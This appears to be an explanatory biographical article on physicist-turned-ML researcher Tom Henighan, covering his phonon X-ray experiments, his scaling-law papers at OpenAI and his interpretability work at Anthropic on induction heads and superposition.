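# Tom Henighan: from physics to scaling laws and the interpretability of language models

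## Henighan's physics research and his move into machine learning

Tom Henighan is a physicist turned machine learning researcher who works on interpretability at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. Henighan studied engineering physics at The Ohio State University, where he finished his undergraduate thesis in 2010, and spent a year at TU Delft in the Netherlands as a Fulbright Scholar. He then earned a doctorate in physics at Stanford, with a dissertation he dates to 2016. After that he worked as a machine learning engineer at Beehive AI, moved to OpenAI (reportedly in July 2019) to study scaling laws, and reportedly joined Anthropic in January 2021 as one of its first employees.

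That outline follows Henighan's own website, which gives no dates for his jobs. The two months come from his page in a people directory, The Org's *Tom Henighan*. Stanford's library record of the dissertation, *Couplings of phonons to light and one another studied with LCLS*, gives 2017 instead of 2016. Another directory, LLMpeople's *Tom Henighan*, lists his Ohio State degree as English, mathematics and philosophy. This is almost certainly a mistake, since his own site and The Org both list engineering physics and a physicist supervised his thesis.

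### Magnetic traps and magnetic tweezers

At Ohio State, Henighan worked with the physicist Ratnasingham Sooryakumar on moving microscopic objects with magnets. The group patterned thin disks of permalloy, a magnetic alloy, onto silicon. An external magnetic field magnetises a disk and creates a trap at its rim that holds a magnetic bead. Rotating the field carries the trap around the rim, and reversing a second, vertical field pushes the bead towards the next disk. At a 2010 conference, Henighan and Chen reported using mobile traps to steer immune and leukaemia cells at up to 20 micrometres a second without damaging them (*Mobile magnetic traps for manipulation of magnetically labeled and unlabeled cells*). For his thesis, *Magnetic Colloidal Micropumps* (2010), Henighan designed three tiny pumps with such beads as the moving parts. He could not yet measure any pumping because beads stuck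 to the metal and fluid crept through the channels even with the pump off. A paper in *Applied Physics Letters* the next year demonstrated a pump driven by a spinning bead.

In Delft he joined the biophysics laboratory of Cees Dekker, which used magnetic tweezers to study single DNA molecules. One end of the molecule sticks to a glass surface and the other to a magnetic bead. Magnets pull and twist the bead while a camera follows it, and the bead's position reveals the molecule's length. The work aimed to measure many molecules at once. For *Magnetic Forces and DNA Mechanics in Multiplexed Magnetic Tweezers* (2012), De Vlaminck, Henighan and colleagues saved compressed images and tracked the beads afterwards, because tracking more than about a hundred in real time was too slow. They also calculated that the force varied across a wide field of view by 24% with the magnets as close as possible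 and by 1.2% with them a millimetre away. Henighan and De Vlaminck contributed equally to the paper.

### How an X-ray laser records atomic vibrations

Henighan did his doctoral research on phonons, under David Reis. Bonds act like springs between the atoms of a crystal, so the atoms vibrate together in waves. A phonon is the smallest unit of such a wave, though physicists also use the word for the wave itself. Each phonon has a frequency and a wavevector, which describes the wave's direction and how close together its crests are. A high wavevector means a short wavelength, down to the spacing of a few atoms. Physicists can use the relation between frequency and wavevector, called the phonon dispersion, to predict a material's heat capacity and the speed of sound in it. But the dispersion does not directly show how phonons pass energy to one another. That exchange underlies thermal expansion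 and limits how well a solid conducts heat.

To observe the exchange, an instrument must resolve short wavelengths and short times. Visible light pulses are short enough, but they carry too little momentum to reach phonons of short wavelength. X-rays from conventional sources carry enough momentum, but their pulses last 100 picoseconds or more (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second), and phonons exchange energy within a few picoseconds. The Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California, met both requirements. Its pulses last tens of femtoseconds (thousandths of a picosecond) and are bright enough to reveal weak scattering.

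Henighan's thesis built on a technique that Trigo, Fuchs and colleagues (2013) had demonstrated on germanium in *Fourier-transform inelastic X-ray scattering from time- and momentum-dependent phonon–phonon correlations*. First, an infrared laser pulse, the pump, strikes the crystal for about 50 femtoseconds. It excites electrons, which weakens the bonds and lowers the frequencies of many phonons by roughly 2.5%. The atoms vibrate with random timing before the pulse, but the sudden weakening affects them all at the same instant, giving their motion a common starting point.

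An X-ray pulse, the probe, arrives after a chosen delay and is so short that the atoms barely move while it passes. A perfectly still crystal would scatter X-rays almost entirely into sharp spots, but vibrations add a faint glow between them. Each detector pixel in that glow corresponds to a wavevector, and its brightness depends on the average squared displacement of the atoms in phonons with that wavevector. Repeating the measurement at many delays shows how the vibration changes over time.

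The square in that average has a consequence that takes some getting used to: the brightness oscillates at twice the phonon's frequency. Take a phonon at 1 terahertz (THz), which completes one cycle per picosecond. The pump creates phonons in pairs with equal frequency f and opposite wavevectors, and the signal depends on the product of their displacements. If each displacement varies as cos(2πft), then

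cos(2πft) × cos(2πft) = ½ [1 + cos(2π · 2f · t)].

The product of two 1 THz oscillations therefore oscillates at 2 THz. In a real crystal the atoms start from random displacements that average to zero, so the calculation follows their spread instead. For a softening of 2.5%, the formula of Trigo and colleagues gives an average squared displacement that rises by about 5% in the first quarter of a picosecond and returns to its starting value at half a picosecond. This pattern then repeats, so the displacement rises twice per phonon cycle.

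The last step is a Fourier transform, a calculation that finds how much of each frequency a signal contains. Applied to the brightness of one pixel over time, it produces a peak at the frequency of the oscillation, which is twice the frequency of the phonon. Doing this for every pixel maps frequency against wavevector over a large part of the dispersion, without any prior model of the forces between atoms. The duration of the scan limits the precision, so a scan of about 5 picoseconds can separate two frequencies only if they are at least about 0.2 THz apart.

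### Phonon pairs, iron and bismuth

Trigo and colleagues had assumed that the light creates phonons in pairs, but the doubled frequency alone could not prove it. A laser can also push a phonon directly, so that the atoms swing back and forth together in what physicists call a coherent state. In a squeezed state, only the spread of displacements pulses. The squared displacement oscillates at twice the phonon frequency in both states. Henighan, Trigo and colleagues (2016) used a second pump pulse to tell them apart in *Control of two-phonon correlations and the mechanism of high-wavevector phonon generation*. A second push stops coherent motion if it comes half a cycle after the first, and squeezed motion if it comes a quarter of a cycle after. For the 1 THz phonon, those delays are 0.5 and 0.25 picoseconds, and the delay that stops one kind of motion strengthens the other. Because the crystal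 contains phonons of many frequencies, the team could use a single fixed delay and look at which frequencies faded and which grew.

In germanium and gallium arsenide, the pattern closely matched the prediction for squeezed phonons, and the prediction had no adjustable parameters. Light thus excites high-wavevector phonons in these crystals mainly in pairs. It brings almost no momentum into the crystal, and momentum is conserved, so the phonons form pairs whose opposite momenta nearly cancel. The preprint, *How to distinguish squeezed and coherent phonons in femtosecond x-ray diffuse scattering* (Henighan, Trigo and colleagues, 2015), had claimed the same result for indium antimonide. The published version withdrew that claim and called the indium antimonide data inconclusive because the statistical errors were too large.

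In a second 2016 paper, *Generation mechanism of terahertz coherent acoustic phonons in Fe*, Henighan, Trigo and colleagues studied coherent motion in a metal. They fired the pump at an iron film 23 nanometres thick. The light heated the electrons, and the resulting sudden stress in the film launched a sound wave. They detected phonons up to 3.5 THz, with frequencies proportional to wavevector. The slope matched the known speed of sound in iron, 5.13 nanometres per picosecond, so the shortest waves detected were about 1.5 nanometres long.

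In the iron paper, the standard model of laser heating, which assigns one temperature to the electrons and another to the atomic lattice, fit the data surprisingly well. Yet calculations showed that the phonons would need more than 10 picoseconds to reach a common temperature, longer than the measurement lasted. The fit also gave a value of 4.4 for a constant linking electron heat to stress, about twice the accepted figure. A different assumption about how fast electrons heat the lattice allowed a similarly good fit with a value of 2.5. Henighan and colleagues concluded that constants obtained this way may be properties of the model rather than of the metal.

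The third experiment measured the coupling between phonons, which was the original aim of the thesis. Teitelbaum, Henighan and colleagues used bismuth, where a laser pulse sets off a strong vibration at 2.85 THz (*Direct Measurement of Anharmonic Decay Channels of a Coherent Phonon*, 2017, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2018). That vibration rhythmically changes the stiffness affecting other phonons. A phonon at half the frequency, about 1.4 THz, gains energy from these changes, much as a child on a swing gains height by crouching and standing twice per swing. As expected, the X-ray signal from these phonons started near zero, grew as energy flowed in, and ran a quarter of a cycle out of step with the main vibration. Phonons that the laser had excited directly would have responded at once.

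The team used the size of the signal to estimate the strength of one coupling at −1.0, meaning that moving the atoms by 1% along the main vibration changes the other phonon's frequency by 1%. Theory predicted −6. Teitelbaum and colleagues described this as agreement within an order of magnitude, which is accurate but generous for a sixfold difference. A later review, *Ultrafast x-ray probes of dynamics in solids* (2021), noted that the measured couplings were smaller than the calculated ones in every channel and that nobody yet understood why. It still credited the experiment as the first to measure such couplings separately for different wavevectors.

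### From Stanford coursework to OpenAI's teaching materials

Henighan began working on machine learning while he was a doctoral student. In 2015, for a Stanford course, he and Scott Kravitz built a model that predicted how members of the US House of Representatives would vote. It used their party and campaign contributions but not their voting history.

In 2017, Henighan worked on two course projects that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The first was a program that answered questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the course staff singled out his poster as outstanding. The second was a version of style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. His program could blend several styles and vary the mixture smoothly across the picture.

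He did the later projects in his own time. In 2018 he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and put it on a web page, where it ran in the visitor's browser. In 2019 he turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and wrote a package that searched for the best strategy at blackjack. After reading Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching materials on the subject, he implemented several algorithms himself and trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. If The Org's date is right, he joined OpenAI that year. On his site, he describes the job at Beehive AI only as machine learning engineering and gives no reason for leaving physics.

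### Neural networks in brief

A digit recogniser like the one from 2018 has most of the parts of a far larger system. A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, here the brightness of each pixel, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple curve or cut-off before passing them on. The last layer produces ten probabilities, one for each digit. The multipliers, and some constants the network adds, are its parameters, which are adjustable and start out random.

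Training sets the model's parameters. The model makes a prediction for an example with a known answer, and a formula turns the prediction into a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, about 2.30 if it was 10%, and zero if it was 100%. The training program then uses calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many examples. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

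A large language model learns from text in the same way. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer, which keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Henighan contributed to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

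A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with the input. For example, a digit recogniser given a 3 and then an 8 uses the same parameters both times but produces different activations.

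## Scaling laws at OpenAI, 2019 to 2021

At OpenAI, Henighan worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it. A large language model costs too much to build by trial and error, so a developer must choose the number of parameters and the amount of data before training starts. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) treats how to divide compute between parameters and data as the core of the subject.

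To find a scaling law, researchers train one network design at many sizes, from tiny to as large as their computing budget allows. They measure each model's loss on data kept out of training and plot it against size on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. If the points fall on a straight line, the relation is a power law, which means that multiplying the size by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor. The researchers then extend the line to predict the loss of models that nobody has trained yet. This step is risky because the line may not stay straight beyond the measured range, even if it fits well within it.

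### Language models and GPT-3

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported such a study of transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated, and the datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only one quantity limited the model, the loss L followed one of three power laws:

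- for the number of parameters N, L = (N₀/N)^0.076
- for the number of training tokens D, L = (D₀/D)^0.095
- for compute C, divided in the best way between size and data, L = (C₀/C)^0.050

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The main result is the exponents, which determine how fast the loss falls with scale. For example, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The shape of the network mattered far less than its size. The team could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

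Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and the contributions statement credits Henighan with the experiments on LSTMs. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. Given the same data and the same 1,024-token passages, LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on the later ones, so much of the transformer's advantage came from its use of distant context.

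Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about five times larger on only twice as much data. They also advised stopping training long before the loss levelled off.

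OpenAI's GPT-3 followed within months, motivated partly by scaling laws. Henighan is fourteenth of the 31 authors on the GPT-3 paper. He does not specify his part in the work on his site.

### Images, video and mathematics

The language results did not show whether the power laws were specific to language. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, October 2020) extended the work to transformers trained on images, video, picture-caption pairs and mathematics problems. Henighan is the first-listed author and shares equal credit with Kaplan and Mor Katz. He ran and analysed the image and video experiments and maintained the experiment and data analysis code. Kaplan ran the mathematics experiments and wrote the paper, and Katz handled the picture-caption models.

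The method barely changed between domains, because a transformer can predict any sequence. For an image, the team listed the red, green and blue values of each pixel, row by row, and the model predicted each value from the ones before it. An 8×8-pixel image becomes 192 tokens, and a 32×32 one becomes 3,072. For video, a separate network first compressed each frame to 256 tokens, and the transformer predicted 16 frames in a row.

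In these domains, the loss bent away from a straight line as models grew. Henighan and colleagues fitted it by adding a constant to the power law:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is model size, compute or amount of data, and x₀ and α are fitted numbers. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks with scale.

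Even the best possible prediction for a fair coin, 50% heads, has an average loss of 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). This loss is irreducible because it comes from the coin's randomness. A model that puts heads at 60% has an average loss of about 0.714, and the extra 0.02 is reducible because a better model would eliminate it. In information theory, the irreducible part is the entropy of the data, and the reducible part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model.

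The exponent α determines how quickly the reducible loss falls with scale. Suppose α is 0.05 for compute, and a model has an irreducible loss of 2.0 and a reducible loss of 1.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. The total loss falls from 3.0 to 2.89, or less than 4%. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

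The table shows the fits that Henighan and colleagues obtained for compute, and the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, calculated from their exponents. The language row uses data from the GPT-3 project and the January paper.

| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | α | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | Growth in best model size from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | no estimate | 0.048 | 10% | 5.4× |
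| Images, 8×8 | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% | 4.4× |
| Images, 16×16 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% | 5.6× |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% | 4.5× |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% | 5.1× |
| Pictures from captions | 1.93 | 0.15 | 29% | 5.0× |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% | 4.9× |

Low-resolution images gave the strongest support for interpreting L∞ as entropy. For 8×8 images, the irreducible loss was estimated at 602 nats per image from the compute trend and 599 from a separate trend based on the amount of data. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of these estimates. By the fitted formula, lowering the reducible loss to one nat per image would take about 1,900 petaflop-days at 8×8 (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), but an infeasible 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop-days at 32×32.

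The mathematics problems match this interpretation less well. A program generated them in areas such as algebra, calculus and probability, and each had a single correct answer, so the true entropy was zero. Yet fitting the loss against compute gave a floor of 0.14, and fitting it against model size gave 0.28. A fitted constant can therefore reflect the training method or the range of models, as well as randomness in the data.

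Kaplan also tested the mathematics models on problems harder than any they had trained on. Larger models did better, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. When a small and a large model had the same training loss, they performed about equally on the harder problems.

### What a picture is worth, and what the last few bits contain

The team used the picture-caption models to test the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words. They measured the loss on a caption with its picture and again with a blank image. The picture lowered the loss by about 8 nats over the whole caption. The largest models had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word of caption, so a picture was worth two to three words.

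That figure applies to 32×32 thumbnails, 2020 models and web captions that often had little to do with the image. It also depended on the method. The estimate was about twice as high at first because blank pictures were unfamiliar to the models, and it fell after the team trained the models further on a mixture that included blanks.

The ImageNet experiment tested whether a model still learns anything useful once its loss is close to the lowest value it can reach. The team took image models trained to predict pixels and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, to name the object in pictures from the ImageNet collection. The pixel-prediction loss at 32×32 resolution was already flattening above about 10 million parameters, but the classification error kept falling as a power law as the models grew. Models of the same sizes trained on ImageNet from scratch began to overfit, fitting their training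 pictures at the expense of new ones.

Henighan and colleagues inferred that the "last few bits" above the irreducible loss contain a good deal of meaning. This makes sense, since most of the loss on an image comes from fine texture, and knowing that the picture shows a dog improves only a few of the pixel predictions. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that pretraining mainly protects large models from overfitting. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, a nearly flat loss curve is a poor reason to stop making models larger.

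An appendix gives an example in which the loss on the correct answer improves smoothly as models get larger, while their answers change in stages. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models of the GPT-3 family favoured small numbers, somewhat larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24.

### A warning about the best model size

The team was most surprised by how closely images, video and mathematics matched language in the last column of the table. In every domain, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7, where C is compute, so ten times the compute called for a model about five times larger and about twice as many tokens.

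Henighan and colleagues also found a reason to distrust the rule. The data trend gives the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. The compute trend falls more steeply, even though training along it adds data only slowly. If both trends continued, they would cross, and beyond that point the compute trend would predict a lower loss than the data allows. At least one of the trends therefore had to break down. The researchers suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change.

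In November 2020, Henighan discussed the paper in *OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling"* (2020), a 33-minute interview on the podcast Last Week in AI. He was on OpenAI's safety team, according to the episode description.

His last scaling-law paper from this period, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), written with Danny Hernandez, Kaplan and McCandlish, dealt with fine-tuning. A model that has already trained on one dataset needs less data from a second one. The paper measures this benefit as "effective data transferred", the extra data that a model starting from scratch would need to do equally well. According to Henighan, this quantity follows predictable trends. His later team at Anthropic used scaling laws when training sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpretability.

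### The 2022 revision

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) revised the balance between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that size and data should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a model would be about 29 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as much data under the 2020 rule, while both would increase tenfold under the 2022 rule.

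The reasoning uses a formula that keeps the irreducible loss, here E, and gives size and data a power law each:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Because C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must train on fewer tokens for a given compute budget. The best model size is the point where the gain from a slightly larger model cancels the harm from less data, which occurs when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. The fitted exponents a and b are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/a), which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives a = 0.35 and B = 2.85A, which reproduce the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

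By that standard, the largest models of the day had been trained on far too little text. GPT-3 was trained on between one and two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the habit of enlarging models without adding data. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much data, and it outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 across a wide range of tasks. This result is stronger evidence than a fitted curve because the team predicted it before training the model.

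The training schedule probably explains part of the difference from 2020. Kaplan and colleagues trained most models for 250,000 steps, gradually shrinking the parameter updates to zero over the run. The small final updates lower the loss considerably, so the loss measured partway through a run is higher than the same model would reach in a shorter run with its own complete schedule. This makes short runs look worse than they are and distorts the estimate of how much data a small compute budget needs. The team had checked that the schedule made little difference to fully trained models, but they advised stopping well short of full training. Henighan and colleagues also took their compute trends from points along training runs, so the agreement they found across domains may be partly due to the shared method.

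Later work has mostly upheld the equal split. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups replicated it, although one found that better data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. The rule minimises only training compute, and smaller models take less compute to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some developers therefore deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

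### Scaling laws in 2026

The 2020 papers measured exponents without explaining them, and Henighan and colleagues ended theirs by asking why the laws hold. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) answer part of that question by using two measurable properties of text to calculate the exponent for data. The first is the rate, n^−β, at which the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. The second is the rate, n^−γ, at which uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as the number n of preceding tokens seen increases.

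In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in the measured links is about P^−1/2. A model can learn a link at distance n only if n^−β exceeds that noise, so the furthest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). The remaining reducible loss is the uncertainty left at that distance, which gives an exponent of γ/(2β). With the made-up values β = 1 and γ = 0.3, 100 times the data extends the usable distance tenfold and halves the reducible loss.

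Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on short children's-style stories and on Wikipedia articles, and it closely matched the measured curves without any adjustable parameters. It assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within the usable distance, and it applies only when data is the bottleneck, so it does not explain the scaling law for model size. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* traces part of that law to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. Henighan later studied superposition at Anthropic.

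Developers still watch the loss closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster.

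A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown, since each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. But such a law describes one set of methods applied at different scales, and OpenAI changed its methods between models. The jump therefore does not refute the law, but it shows that an extrapolation can be far off when methods improve.

There are also ordinary explanations for the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI may have had a backlog of improvements to apply. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues this in more detail, partly from outside estimates. Mowshowitz also notes that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the results, and that the held-out sample was small.

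Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure when they set safety limits on AI progress. Kaplan, who led the 2020 research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. He is more doubtful about basing a limit on loss, because it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

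## Early work at Anthropic: infrastructure and superposition

Henighan describes himself as one of Anthropic's first employees. Some directories call him a co-founder, but he is not one. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says in STVP's recorded talk *Helpful Honest Harmless AI* (2024) that seven people left OpenAI together and founded the company. Inter Capital's page for investors, *Meet the father of Claude*, lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. The company's stock market filing also shows seven co-founders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Only Ben Mann's status is unclear. The filing omits him from the group of founders who will control the company, but Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a cofounder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders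 who will control Anthropic*).

### The research cluster and the first interpretability papers

Henighan says he helped build and manage some of Anthropic's core infrastructure for training and evaluating large language models. A large model needs many chips working at once, and software has to divide the calculation among them. Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan led work on developing that software, and most of the technical staff contributed. Henighan, Mann and Nicholas Joseph were core contributors. Henighan and Nova DasSarma also managed the research cluster, the pool of computers that ran the experiments, and kept it stable.

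Because of this work, Henighan's name is marked with a dagger, for core infrastructure contributors, on Anthropic's first two interpretability papers. He does not have the asterisk that both papers use for core research contributors.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reverse-engineered attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The team found that two-layer models develop "induction heads", which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If an invented name such as Orla Quint has appeared once, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Quint" the next time "Orla" appears.

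*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. Models with more than one layer gained most of this ability in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. Disabling the heads greatly reduced this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

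That short period also leaves a visible bump in the loss curve, which Olsson and colleagues saw as a possible link between interpretability and scaling laws. One-layer transformers cannot form induction heads, which may explain why they had not followed the scaling laws of 2020. How much in-context learning depends on induction heads is still unsettled. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the evidence for the heads as robust, but says only that they "may be critical" for in-context learning.

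Henighan also co-authored *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and three 2022 papers: *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

### Superposition

An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers with layers of neurons, units that each produce a single activation. The team left neurons out of the 2021 study because it had made little progress in understanding them. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher cannot assume that an active neuron indicates one particular concept.

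Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can store more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. It assumes that the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to store more features, but the features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too.

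Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a network small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one invented feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

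h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of parameters, and its column Wᵢ is the direction in which the model stores feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of these directions. The model then adds a constant b for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over all features.

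Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. With sparser features it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with still sparser ones it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

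The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the model can keep either feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions. The researchers could calculate the loss for each option, and the best option changes where two of the loss curves cross. They compared this to a phase change in physics, such as water freezing.

### Five features in two dimensions

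The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Its five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72° apart around a circle. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the others. The table gives the model's output when b is zero and each active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
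|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes both negative overlaps, leaving a faint error in the outputs for its two neighbours. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they nearly cancel each other, and the strongest output is for feature 2, which is inactive.

Sparsity makes it rare for two or more features to be active at once. If each of the five features is zero 95% of the time, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one and only 2% have two or more. The model therefore gains more from storing all five features than it loses from occasionally confusing them.

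A negative b can also suppress the neighbours, but it makes smaller values come out too low. To remove the neighbours completely and still restore a value of 1 correctly, the model would need directions about 1.2 long and a b of about −0.45. A feature with a true value of 0.5 would then come out as 0.28. The trained models were a compromise, with a slightly negative b and slightly longer directions.

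Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature occupies. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared overlaps of all features, including itself, with that vector's direction. In the pentagon, this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 0.4, or two dimensions divided among five features. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at values matching opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

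Henighan had a modest part in the 2022 paper, which credits him and twelve others with conversations that shaped the theory. In a comment added to the paper, he and Olah reported that the shapes often became cleaner when more features shared the available space and training lasted longer. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

### Storing examples instead of features

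The 2022 models trained on an unlimited supply of new examples, so they had nothing to memorise. Real models train on limited data and can sometimes repeat passages word for word. A network could memorise passages by reserving one neuron for each, but that would be very wasteful. Superposition would suit the task better, because two memorised passages never occur at the same point in a text and so cannot interfere with each other.

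In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues tested this idea by training the same toy model on a fixed set of T examples. Olah had predicted that the effect would appear in roughly this setting. Henighan ran the experiments with help from Tristan Hume and Nelson Elhage, did the careful tuning needed to produce the effect, and drafted the paper.

Each example had 10,000 equally important features, each with a 0.999 probability of being zero, so about ten were active at a time. The team scaled every example to length 1 and mainly studied models with two dimensions, which they could plot directly. They updated each model 50,000 times, using the whole dataset for each update. Mild weight decay, which pushes parameters towards smaller values, discouraged extreme solutions.

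When there were few examples, the model represented each one as if it were a feature. A plot of the feature directions looked like a tangle, but the compressed examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. Five examples made a pentagon, just as five features had in the earlier work, and each example occupied two-fifths of a dimension.

This works because the examples barely overlap. Two random examples share 0.01 active features on average, so only about one pair in a hundred shares any. The model also receives one example at a time, which rules out the kind of confusion in the second row of the table. Each corner of the polygon lies further out in its own direction than any other corner, so a suitable b can single it out. With unlimited numerical precision, the model could memorise any number of examples that share no features.

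With roughly 10,000 or more examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon instead, and the model largely ignored the other 9,995. These five directions also work for new examples, whereas a polygon of memorised examples is useful only for the training data.

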